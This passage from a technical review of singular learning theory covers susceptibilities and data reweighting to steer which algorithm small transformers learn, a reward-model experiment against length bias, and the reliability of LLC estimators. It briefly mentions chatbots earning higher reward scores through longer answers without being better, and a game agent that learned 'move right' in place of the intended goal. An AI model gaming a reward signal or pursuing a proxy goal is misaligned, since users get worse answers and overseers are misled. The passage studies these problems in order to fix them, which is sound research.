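Δμ = nβ Xᵀ Δh

where Xᵀ is the response matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, so that each component has a row. This equation restates the definition of susceptibility for many data shifts at once. To interpret a network, researchers measure X and read it. Patterning instead fixes Δμ and solves for Δh.

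Usually there are far more tokens than components, so many different reweightings would give the same Δμ. Some targets are also out of reach. If two heads respond identically to all data, no reweighting can affect one without the other. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, written †, deals with both problems. It gives the smallest Δh, measured by the sum of its squares, that produces the target or comes as close to it as possible:

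Δh = (1/nβ) (Xᵀ)† Δμ

Suppose there are two heads and two kinds of data, and nβXᵀ is

| | Extra weight on data A | Extra weight on data B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 2 |

We want to raise head 1's observable by 1 and leave head 2's unchanged. The pseudoinverse here is the ordinary inverse, and applying it means adding 2/3 to the weight of A and subtracting 1/3 from the weight of B. Head 1's observable then changes by 2 × 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, and head 2's by 2/3 − 2/3 = 0.

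Now suppose the heads respond almost alike, with 1.9 in place of each 1. To get the same result, we would have to add 5.13 to A and take 4.87 from B. The matrix multiplies a change in the direction (1, 1), which raises both kinds of data together, by 3.9, and a change in the direction (1, −1), which swaps one kind for the other, by only 0.1. These factors are its singular values. The target (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), and the pseudoinverse divides each half by its singular value, giving 0.13 of (1, 1) plus 5 of (1, −1).

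Dividing by a small number also magnifies measurement errors. If we measured the 1.9s as 1.95, the answer would roughly double, to adding 10.1 and taking away 9.9. If we measured them as 2.05, the signs of the answer would reverse. In the first matrix, an error of 0.05 would change the answer for A only from 0.67 to 0.69.

Elliott and Murfet show that an error of size δ in the measurements produces an error of order δ/σ² in the part of the answer that depends on a singular value σ. They recommend ridge regularization, which replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + κ) for a small constant κ. With κ = 0.09, the answer to the second example calls for smaller changes, adding 0.63 to A and taking 0.37 from B. But these would raise the two observables by 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 1 and 0. The regularized answer is stable because it leaves out most of the change that the data can barely produce.

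### Speeding up and blocking the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the shared two-layer transformer. The second principal component of its response matrix pairs a pattern across heads, which separates the induction circuit from the other heads, with a pattern across tokens. When the target is exactly one component's pattern across heads, the formula reduces to reweighting tokens in proportion to their scores on that component. The experiment therefore tests whether the component matters in training, but avoids the difficult part of the inversion.

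They multiplied the loss on each token by a weight, using *a* for tokens at the far induction end of the component, 1 for tokens at the other end, and intermediate values for tokens in between. With *a* = 0, the network still reads the tokens at the far induction end as context but learns nothing from predicting them.

Wang and Murfet trained four models at each of four values of a, with the a = 1 models as controls. Scoring every token took a lot of computation, so they scored enough text for about 4,000 training steps and repeated it until around step 20,000. Even so, the scoring took about 500 times as much computation as training the original model.

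| Weight on induction tokens | Induction heads | Variance explained by the second component (one model each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 (control) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger than in the control | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger than in the control, often three | 2.16% |

Wang and Murfet identified induction heads by where the heads attend, which doesn't depend on SGLD or the response matrix. Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. They plot the timing as curves over training and do not say how many steps earlier the circuit formed. The second component explained no more variance in the models with extra induction heads than in the control, so its share of the variance is not a simple measure of the circuit's strength.

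The intervention had side effects. Setting a = 0 also changed the susceptibilities for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. In a comparison of one model per setting, every altered weighting gave a higher loss on ordinary text than the control, and a = 0 gave the highest.

The result shows that learning to predict these tokens makes the circuit form, as anyone who knows what an induction head does would expect. A simple rule that flags the second half of every repeated pair would select many of the same tokens, and Wang and Murfet did not compare their weights with such a rule or with random reweighting. The experiment therefore does not show that susceptibilities are a better way to choose data than the judgment of someone who already understands the circuit.

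In two further experiments, the researchers changed the training data by hand, guided by the token plots that had shown the spacing fin. Replacing runs of spaces with single spaces broke up the fin. Replacing half of all closing curly brackets with runs of 1 to 50 brackets produced a new fin, in which tokens were ordered by the number of brackets before them. These experiments did not use the pseudoinverse, but they show that deliberate changes to the training data affect susceptibilities.

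### Two rules that fit the same strings

Patterning faces a harder test when two algorithms perform equally well on the training data. Wang and Murfet took such a task from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), who trained 270 small transformers for *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* The models label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false, and two rules fit all the training labels:

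- Equal-Count: the string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, in any order.
- Nested: the string is true if the counts are equal and, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

The rules disagree only on strings with equal counts in a wrong order. Li and colleagues left all of these out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as a test. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind they had trained on, but their results on the test strings fell into separate groups.

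One group of models followed neither rule there and instead called a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis. They cannot have relied on this First-Symbol rule for ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the false ones.

| String | In the training data? | Nested | Equal-Count | First-Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Yes | True | True | True |
| `(()(((` | Yes | False | False | True |
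| `())(()` | No | False | True | True |
| `))((` | No | False | True | False |

First-Symbol appeared only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. No one-layer model learned Nested. Deeper models could learn either Nested or Equal-Count, depending partly on the random seed. Weight decay made Nested more common in two-layer models but Equal-Count more common in three-layer models, so neither rule is simpler for every architecture.

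Because both rules fit the training data, the free energy formula favors whichever solution has the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore tried to change the LLC of one solution relative to the other. Their observables were the excess losses of the whole network near a Nested solution and near an Equal-Count solution. If χᴺ and χᴱ are the susceptibilities of these observables to extra weight on a training string, the pseudoinverse favors Nested by giving each string a change in weight proportional to

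(a + b)χᴱ − (b + c)χᴺ

where a is the sum of (χᴺ)² over all strings, c is the sum of (χᴱ)², and b is the sum of χᴺχᴱ. If b = 0 and a = c, this is proportional to the gap χᴱ − χᴺ. Wang and Murfet used the gap as an approximation.

1. They measured susceptibilities to 1,024 training strings in 30 of the existing models, all with two or three layers.
2. They averaged the values over the three models closest to Nested and over the three closest to Equal-Count, and ranked the strings by the gap.
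3. They looked at the false strings at each extreme and described what those strings had in common.
4. They generated thousands more strings that fitted each description and used them to replace other false strings in the training data.
5. They trained 100 new models on the original data and 100 on each modified dataset.

The added strings ranged from "almost nested" to "almost equal". An example of the first type is `(()())))`, which would be correct without the last two parentheses. An example of the second is `))()()`, in which the counts of opening and closing parentheses differ by two and closing parentheses are ahead for much of the string. The prediction was that adding almost nested strings would raise the LLC of Nested, and that adding almost equal strings would raise the LLC of Equal-Count. All of these strings are false under both rules, so the new data gave no direct information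 about which rule was right.

To check the predictions, Wang and Murfet estimated the LLCs of 15 existing models on each dataset, without changing the models' weights. They plotted the estimates and described how these differed from the estimates on the original data. Accuracy on the test strings is 1 for a model that always follows Nested and 0 for one that always follows Equal-Count.

| Training data | LLC of Nested solutions | LLC of Equal-Count solutions | Mean test accuracy of 100 new models |
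|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Much higher | Almost unchanged | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Much lower | Slightly lower | 0.497 |

On the original data, most models learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested. With more almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. With more almost-equal strings, more models learned Nested than on the original data. The means don't give exact counts of models, because some models follow a rule only partly.

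The choice of algorithm moved in the predicted direction both times, but one of the LLC predictions failed. The almost-equal strings lowered the LLC of Equal-Count instead of raising it. They lowered the LLC of Nested by more, so the comparison still shifted in Nested's favor. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data was too large for a linear approximation. Almost-nested strings make up about 0.5% of randomly generated strings but more than a third of the false examples in the modified dataset. Almost-equal strings went from about 4% to about 70%.

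The prediction may also have failed because χ leaves out the direct effect of measuring the excess loss on different data. The sign of χ therefore need not match the sign of the change in the estimated LLC, even for a tiny shift.

The results may have a simple explanation. The counts differ by two in both kinds of string, so both should be about equally hard for a network that counts. Almost-nested strings should be harder for a network that checks nesting to reject, because they break the nesting condition only at their last two positions, while almost-equal strings usually break it at many. This fits the LLC estimates, which changed mainly for the Nested solutions. Wang and Murfet found these strings by ranking measurements, which is better evidence for the method than the induction experiment gives, although a person might have found them by thinking about the task.

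### Reward models that prefer long answers

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied patterning to a much larger network with a practical fault. The network was a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a score r. Developers use such scores to train chatbots. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred, and its loss on a pair is

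ℓ = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a lead of 2 for the preferred response gives 0.13.

Reward models often favor long or heavily formatted responses, so a chatbot can earn a higher score without giving a better answer. The bias begins in the data. In open preference datasets, the longer response is preferred 56–63% of the time, and training turns this mild tendency into a strong one.

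Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion weights, on 74,508 pairs from the public Skywork collection. They measured its bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response is the more elaborate one in Easy pairs and the less elaborate one in Hard pairs, while both have the same style in Normal pairs. The trained model chose the correct response in 87.6% of Easy pairs but only 42.4% of Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing.

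The observables were the average losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. These susceptibilities are closely related to the Bayesian influence function and do not involve any component of the network. The experiment therefore tests whether inverting the response matrix can change behavior, but does not test the link between data and internal structure.

The target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower loss on Normal and Hard pairs. Each training pair j received the weight

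ρ_j = 1 + αs_j

where s is the pseudoinverse solution for the target and α sets the strength. Wang and colleagues selected the target and α = 250 after retraining with several combinations. About 5.3% of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value, a shortcut that only approximates a negative weight.

They also tried a finer target with fifteen observables, which divided each of the three kinds of pairs into five subjects: chat, code, mathematics, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives average accuracies over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark of reward models.

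| | Original data | Three observables | Fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| All of RM-Bench | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three observables, accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2. The gain was 36 points for chat and 0.3 for code. The worst side effect was a drop in accuracy on Easy pairs from 96.3% to 52.2% for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

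Wang and colleagues traced this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and 27% had their labels swapped, which taught the model to prefer the refusal. When Wang and colleagues reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard pairs remained. This is a useful causal test because it changed only the weights of a small, identified group of examples.

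The finer target nearly removed the same side effect, leaving a fall of only 1.7 points. But it swapped the labels of 18.1% of the pairs and lowered the RewardBench 2 score more.

The weights did more than penalize length. A pair's weight had a correlation of only −0.23 with how much longer its preferred response was. Wang and colleagues also tested weights based on length alone. In a single run, these raised accuracy on Hard pairs to 72.0%, but reduced it to 46.3% on Easy pairs and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. They had tuned the strength of the weighting for patterning but not for this baseline, and they acknowledge that a different strength might have given a better balance. There is little sign of a separate effect on formatting, since the correlations between the weights and formatting almost vanished among pairs of similar length.

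The closest published alternative is SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders to suppress formatting features while a reward model runs. Its best gain on Hard pairs is 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 points when its developers used RM-Bench examples to choose the features. SteerRM was tested on different reward models, so the comparison is rough. It needs no retraining, while measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful chips. Better data can help far more than either method. A Skywork model of similar size, from a project that curated 26 million preference pairs, scores 86.5% on Hard pairs.

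The 14.2-point gain is probably a somewhat high estimate of how much patterning reduces bias. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings. A fresh test of length bias would be more convincing.

### Cause, direction and size

The retrained models differed from their controls only in the training data or its weighting, and each main comparison covered several random seeds, so the changes in the data caused the differences in the models. This is stronger evidence than a match in timing or agreement with ablations. It does not show that the theory correctly explains how the data had this effect, since a network might respond to the same data for reasons that have little to do with the posterior around w*.

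The predicted directions of change were mostly correct. Induction heads became rarer or more common as intended, both parentheses datasets shifted the choice of algorithm in the intended direction, and the reward model improved on Hard pairs but got worse on Easy ones. However, the LLC of Equal-Count fell when it was predicted to rise, and accuracy on Normal pairs fell slightly although the target was a lower loss there.

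The first-order formula may not reliably predict the size of changes in loss. In the reward model experiment, it predicts that the losses will change by αβ times the target. Since αβ was about 1, the average loss on Hard pairs should have fallen by about 2. A loss cannot be negative, so it would have had to start above 2, which is about three times the loss of a model that gives every response the same score.

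Wang and colleagues also tested the target (4, −1, −2) with α = 100. The formula predicts a rise of 1.6 in the Easy loss and a fall half as large, 0.8, in the Hard loss. But accuracy changed more on Hard pairs, where it rose by 9.2 points, than on Easy pairs, where it fell by 6.8. Accuracy and loss are different measures, but this result gives no reason to trust the predicted sizes. Wang and colleagues say that the theory supplies only the direction of the intervention, and that the intervention's success at this strength is an empirical finding.

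A first-order approximation also has to hold over a whole training run. Researchers measure the response matrix at w*, after training, but the new data weights apply from the first step, when the network has none of the structure the matrix describes. Small early differences can grow, because what a network learns first affects what it learns next. Retraining may then lead to a different region of weight space, which was the goal in the parentheses task.

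The reward model results also hint that the local theory is not the whole explanation. Weights computed for Gemma 2 9B raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 16.0 points in the 2B version and 13.6 in the 27B version, although nobody had measured susceptibilities in either. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The posterior around one network's parameters gives no direct information about another network, so the successful transfers suggest that the weights identify something about the preference pairs that similar models learn in similar ways.

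Wang and Murfet propose to measure susceptibilities repeatedly during training and adjust the data as the network changes. The linear approximation would then need to hold only for a short time at each step. This would also make it easier to test predictions about the size of changes in the observables. Researchers could apply a series of small reweightings, continue training briefly after each one, and compare the predicted changes with the actual ones.

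## How far the estimates can be trusted

Almost all refined LLCs and susceptibilities so far have been estimated from samples of the localized posterior, and Baker and colleagues call sampling quality the main limitation of their method. The estimates can contain errors even when all the data come from the training distribution. They also depend on the sampler's settings, many checkpoints are not minima, and Bayesian learning is only a model of ordinary training.

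### Sampling where the answer is known

The usual proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution assume that the gradient of the loss grows at most in proportion to the distance from w*. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) prove in *From Global to Local* that this assumption fails for deep linear networks with more than one layer. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than the distance.

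Sampling can diverge even for a single weight with an excess loss of w⁴. At the settings Baker and colleagues used (nβ = 30, γ = 300 and a step size ε of 0.001), one step without noise moves w to 0.85w − 0.06w³. If |w| is above about 5.6, the step ends farther from w* = 0 than it started, and the chain diverges. But the localization term keeps typical samples within about 0.06 of w*, so a chain of a few hundred steps will almost never reach that threshold. This makes it plausible that sampling near w* works even though the general proofs do not apply. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the full explanation as an open problem.

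Without a guarantee, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on deep linear networks, where theory gives the exact coefficient. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the smallest coefficient of any perfect solution, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient of a particular solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed solutions whose coefficients they could calculate. They built the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to about 100 million weights, and more typical solutions in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

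They compared plain SGLD with four other samplers. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt the steps to the gradients they have recently met, while SGHMC and SGNHT use momentum. On the most degenerate solutions:

- Every sampler had an average relative error of about zero at some step size. With plain SGLD, however, many chains broke down numerically at those same step sizes.
- RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million weights, narrower at 100 million and doubtful at 100,000.
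- RMSPropSGLD was the easiest to tune. If the step size was too large, its estimates rose far above d/2, the largest value the theory allows.

In a four-layer transformer, RMSPropSGLD also gave more consistent curves for single attention heads than plain SGLD. Plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number without obvious warning. Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD for their susceptibilities.

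In the small networks, however, plain SGLD was accurate on typical solutions but gave values that were too low on the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers gave values that were too high on typical solutions. The error therefore depends on degeneracy, which is what the estimate is supposed to measure. The deep linear networks in the benchmark also lack some kinds of degeneracy, such as the flat-bottomed valley of w⁴, because their coefficients always equal half the number of constrained directions.

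Even a good sampler produces correlated draws, because each step starts from the last. In a flat direction at Baker and colleagues' settings, successive values of a weight w have a correlation of 0.85, and 200 draws estimate the average of w² about as accurately as 32 independent draws would. Running more chains reduces the random error but cannot remove a bias that all the chains share.

### What the settings change

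As in the earlier quadratic example, the localization term makes gentle directions count for less than their true contribution of 1/2. For an excess loss of ½Hw², where H is the curvature, and very small steps, a direction contributes

nβH / (2(nβH + γ))

The next table applies this formula to the settings of four studies. Two of them measured susceptibilities, so for those the table shows what an LLC estimate would be at the same settings.

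| Source | Network | nβ | γ | Estimate at curvature 1 | Curvature needed for an estimate of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock and Hoogland | Deep linear networks | 72,400 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00001 |
| Wang and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | 30 | 200 | 0.065 | 6.7 |
| Baker and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | 30 | 300 | 0.045 | 10 |
| Gordon and colleagues | Pythia-14M | 3 | 300 | 0.005 | 100 |

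The sampler benchmark therefore used settings at which the localization term hardly matters, while the language model studies used settings at which it dominates in all but the steepest directions. Success on the benchmark shows that a sampler can follow its target distribution, but not that the distributions used for language models give the true coefficient.

The low values of nβ also limit how fine a pattern the estimates can detect. Because the loss is an average per token, the posterior at nβ = 30 is about as concentrated as it would be after 30 tokens of evidence, although the two-layer model trained on about five billion. At nβ = 3 and γ = 300, the posterior differs noticeably from random noise only in directions with a curvature of tens or more. This may be one reason Gordon and colleagues still found more than half as many clusters with random noise as with posterior sampling.

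The estimate can miss almost all of the contribution from degenerate directions. For example, the true coefficient for an excess loss of w₁²w₂² is 1/2. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives the exact average for this loss with a localization term centered on zero. The formula gives an estimate of 0.43 at nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25, but 0.0003 at nβ = 30 and γ = 300.

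Cullen and colleagues describe a partial remedy for the bias from a finite nβ. They estimate the LLC at several values of nβ, fit a line to the estimates as a function of 1/log(nβ), and extend it to 1/log(nβ) = 0. In Cai's example with γ = 0.25, the exact averages are 0.429 at nβ = 10,000 and 0.447 at nβ = 1,000,000. A line through these two points gives 0.48, much closer to 1/2. But the sampler moves more slowly and the estimates become noisier at a larger nβ, and the sampler may move to another solution if nβ is too small.

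The step size introduces an error in the opposite direction. Cai calculates it exactly for a quadratic loss. In the notation used here, the contribution becomes

nβH / ((nβH + γ)(2 − s)), where s = ε(nβH + γ)/2

When the steps are very small, s is close to zero and the earlier formula holds. At Baker and colleagues' settings, a direction with a curvature of 10 contributes 0.29 instead of 0.25. At a curvature of 100, it contributes 2.6 instead of 0.45, which is more than five times the most that any single direction can truly contribute. Above a curvature of about 123, the chain diverges. The estimate can therefore underestimate the contribution of gentle directions and overestimate that of steep ones.

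Researchers choose settings by looking at how the loss changes along each chain. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) lists common reasons to reject a setting: the loss has large spikes, never levels off, or is strongly correlated from step to step, or separate chains level off at different values. These checks detect unstable sampling but not overly strong localization. A large γ makes chains level off quickly at similar values, so a setting that returns 0.045 instead of 0.5 can pass every check. The paper leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work.

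### Why order is safer than value

Researchers usually compare estimates across heads or checkpoints rather than relying on the absolute numbers. If every estimate is too low by the same factor, the order is still right. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often samplers put two networks in the correct order. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD began to order networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values.

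But the ranking of heads by estimated coefficient can also be wrong. Suppose one head has ten constrained directions with a curvature of 1, and another has five with a curvature of 100. The true coefficients are 5 and 2.5. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, even with perfect sampling, the estimates are about 0.45 and 2.3, so the simpler head appears more complex.

Comparisons are safest when the curvatures have a similar spread, as they probably do for one head at neighboring checkpoints. Comparisons between different heads, or of one head on different data, need more support from other methods. Ablations give some support for the two-layer transformer, since they rank its heads in almost the same order. Because nobody knows the true coefficients of whole language models, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses compression as an independent check.

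We could also define the number as the average rise in loss at the stated nβ and γ, instead of treating it as an approximation to λ. It would then be a valid measurement of the network's sensitivity at a certain scale, but we could no longer use the theorems about λ to interpret it.

### Noise from small batches

Experimenters evaluate the loss at each sampled set of weights on a small batch of data, so the recorded loss is noisy. This matters little for the usual LLC estimator, which averages the losses, because random errors tend to cancel. It matters much more for an alternative based on their variance:

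λ ≈ (nβ)² · Var(L)

The statistician Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019. It does not use the loss at w*, which is an advantage when w* is not a minimum. But noise always increases a variance, and the formula multiplies the increase by (nβ)².

In June 2026, Cai published a correction called the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE).

1. At each sampled set of weights, evaluate the loss on several independent batches that play no part in the sampling.
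2. Average these losses, and calculate the variance of the averages across all the sampled weights.
3. Use the differences between batches at the same weights to estimate how much of that variance is noise.
4. Subtract the noise and multiply the remainder by (nβ)².

Cai proves that the correction is right on average, whatever path the sampler has taken. In a test with an excess loss of w² and artificial noise, the correct value at the chosen step size was 0.554. The uncorrected variance gave 6.83, and SIVE gave 0.576.

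Cai then measured five small networks as they learned to classify handwritten digits. Between epochs 40 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. The two estimates moved in opposite directions in all five networks. At epoch 40, noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected value. Noise can therefore reverse the apparent trend, although the size of the rise in the corrected estimate depended on the localization strength.

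SIVE does not correct for the step size, noisy gradients, or a chain that has explored too little. It also does not apply directly to susceptibilities, though these are covariances and can have a similar problem. If the same noisy estimate of L goes into both factors of a per-token susceptibility, the variance of the noise is added to the result. This amount is the same for every token, so Baker and colleagues remove it when they subtract the mean over tokens.

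### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition of the LLC requires a ball around w* in which no point has a lower loss than w*. During training, a network often passes near saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. No such ball exists at a saddle. If the excess loss is w₁² − w₂², half of every ball around zero has a lower loss than the center. As the allowed excess loss t shrinks, the volume of acceptable weights approaches the volume of this half instead of zero. Halving t then hardly changes the volume, so the formula gives λ = 0. Adding a hundred steep upward directions to the loss would not change this result.

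The estimator returns a number even at a saddle, because the localization term keeps the samples nearby. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction with curvature −1 contributes −0.06 to the estimate, and one with curvature −9 contributes −4.5. At curvature −10, the localization is too weak to hold the chain, which moves downhill until the loss curves upwards again.

A slope has a similar effect. Cai shows that a gradient g lowers the usual estimate by (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ if the loss is otherwise flat. In the digit classifiers, the usual estimate averaged −3,161 after the first epoch and became positive only at epoch 9. A negative value is a clear warning, but the variance-based estimator can hide the problem because it turns the same slope into a positive contribution of equal size.

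*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) therefore treats the estimate as an approximation to the true LLC only near a local minimum. Chen and Murfet offer some reassurance by arguing that estimates can be stable away from strict minima, since a finite nβ blurs small dips in the loss. Ji and colleagues instead computed the loss against the checkpoint's own predictions, but the estimate then measures how easily the network's outputs change, whether or not the change would improve them.

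### What the consistency theorem covers

The definition of a susceptibility uses the population loss, but an experimenter has only n examples. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove that the difference between the covariance calculated from the examples and the population version tends to zero in probability as nβ → ∞ and β → 0. The result holds for degenerate models, and the default β = 1/log n meets both conditions.

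The theorem covers a broad class of observables, including the excess loss of a single component. Its main assumptions are:

- The examples are independent draws from the true distribution.
- The possible weights form a closed and bounded region.
- The model's probabilities depend on the weights analytically, meaning that a power series describes them near every point.
- The log-probability ratio between the true distribution and the model, and the change in the data, have finite fourth moments, which rules out very heavy tails.
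- The observable does not vary too much from example to example relative to its average.

With one more condition of this kind, the estimator is also unbiased in the limit.

This is a useful foundation because the classical theory of influence functions breaks down when the Hessian has no inverse. But it describes a limit, and experiments at nβ = 3 or 30 may be far from it. A component's susceptibility also shrinks as nβ grows, in proportion to 1/(nβ)² in the simplest examples, so a difference that tends to zero may still be large relative to the susceptibility. Elliott and Murfet assume exact averages over the posterior and explicitly leave aside the errors of SGLD.

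### From the posterior to continued training

Even a perfectly estimated susceptibility would describe a Bayesian learner, whereas SGD follows one path through weight space that depends on the learning rate, the order of the data and the number of steps. The best evidence that posterior measurements are informative about training comes from retraining experiments, including the patterning experiments and one on an image classifier, where the Bayesian influence function (BIF) matched the best existing method.

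*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) compares the BIF, throughout the training of a deep linear network, with the change in loss when the network trains without one example. The correlation varied smoothly with β, γ and the step size, so small errors in tuning should not lower it much. But the main comparison uses the settings that gave the highest correlation, so it shows the best case. Choosing settings this way also requires the retraining that the BIF is meant to replace.

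*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (November 2026) directly measures how one-layer transformers learning modular addition respond when training continues. Training continued from each of 114 checkpoints in three pairs of runs. One run in each pair had its weight decay tripled for 200 steps, and the other did not. Both runs saw the same batches in the same order, so they differed only in weight decay.

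After 500 steps, the effect on test loss was highly reproducible. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the combined variance from checkpoints and repeated runs. This share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000, as random differences between runs accumulated.

The study then tests whether 15 simple measurements of a checkpoint, such as statistics of its weights and gradients, can identify checkpoints in other runs that will respond similarly. The measurements helped predict the response within a run. They also appeared to improve matching across runs by 16.1%, but 30% of control analyses with shuffled measurements did at least as well.

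None of the 15 measurements is an LLC or a susceptibility, and the intervention changed an optimizer setting, weight decay, rather than the data. The negative result therefore concerns whether those measurements can match checkpoints across runs, not whether susceptibilities predict continued training. Researchers could test that prediction with the same design by making a small data shift instead and comparing each component's response with its susceptibility. Given the fall in reproducibility, the response would probably be best measured within a few hundred steps.

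### What better estimates would cost

Longer chains, smaller steps and more repetitions would reduce several of these errors, but all of them require more compute. Baker and colleagues give the compute needed for susceptibilities as mr(T + kF), which grows in proportion to the number of components and the number of sampling steps. If a training step (T) takes as much compute as three runs of the network (3F), then with 13 probe datasets (k = 13) each sampling step takes about five times as much compute as it would without them.

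The estimates cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, or roughly $5 and $13 per attention head, for one checkpoint and one choice of settings. Halving the step size while letting the chains explore as far would roughly double these costs. For the per-token measurements on the two-layer model, Baker and colleagues halved the draws per chain to 100 and cut the batch size from 64 to 16.

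Measuring susceptibilities should take less compute relative to training as models grow. Wang and Murfet estimate that training the small transformer took about 15 million runs of the network on a text, and that the susceptibilities for one checkpoint took about 40 million. They expect training compute to grow with the square of a model's size, if developers also increase the data in the most efficient way. The compute for susceptibilities grows only in proportion to size if the number of components is fixed. Doubling the model's size would then quadruple the compute for training and double the compute for the measurement. Larger models usually have more components, but the number grows slowly, and the two Pythia models have 384 heads each.

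Estimating the LLC of a whole network takes less compute because it needs only one set of chains instead of one for each component. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* estimated it for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Baker and colleagues see no practical obstacle to measuring susceptibilities in models with 10 billion weights. They are less sure the results would be easy to interpret, because principal component analysis alone is unlikely to be enough for models that have learned more complex patterns.

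## Three ways to probe behavior that training data leaves open

Even perfectly accurate estimates on training data might not reveal how a network will behave on other inputs, because networks that perform equally well in training can still differ in deployment. Measurements on deployment-like data might expose such differences. There are at least three ways to make these measurements, and their results differ greatly even for a model with two weights.

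### Agreement in training and disagreement elsewhere

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem is central to AI alignment, which it defines as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. Most current alignment methods, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or training on human preferences, work by changing the training data. But many settings of the weights can fit the same data equally well. Some compute their answers in different ways, so they may give different answers on new inputs. Tests can't rule this out if the test inputs resemble the training inputs.

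*Math for AI safety* gives a well-known example from a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and it still did so when the researchers put the coin somewhere else. In training, "move right" and "go to the coin" had led to the same actions. The two rules in the parentheses task are another such pair.

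Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that researchers must study a network's internal structure as well as its performance. Almost by definition, two networks with different outputs must compute something differently. It is harder to show that researchers can find the difference in advance and recognize which version is intended.

When two solutions fit the training data equally well, more data of the same kind would make a Bayesian learner more confident in the simpler one, whether or not it was the intended one. This is because the free energy formula increasingly favors the solution with the lower learning coefficient as the number of training examples, n, grows.

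Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also describe a problem that more data can solve. Even if the intended behavior has the lowest possible loss, a simpler solution with a slightly higher loss can be more probable while n is small. They worry that the intended behavior may require many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut that works on most training examples needs fewer effective parameters.

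They cite work by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that ordinary training can follow this pattern. Transformers trained to learn linear regression from examples in their input first approached a solution with a lower estimated LLC, then later converged to one with a higher LLC. But in that case the simpler solution generalized and the more complex one had memorized the training tasks, so a low LLC is not in itself a warning sign.

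### What the training loss can reflect

Theory gives some reason to think that measurements on training data could distinguish between solutions that perform equally well. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) show that the loss surface can have different shapes around two programs with the same outputs. They study Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. A universal machine runs each program by reading its code from a tape, and they let each reading go wrong with some probability. This places the separate programs in a continuous space, where each has a learning coefficient.

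For each entry i in the code and each input x, let g_i(x) be the number of ways that a single error in reading that entry can make the output wrong. Murfet and Troiani replace the loss with a polynomial H that has the same geometry and prove that

½ ∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = average of g_i(x)g_j(x) over the training inputs

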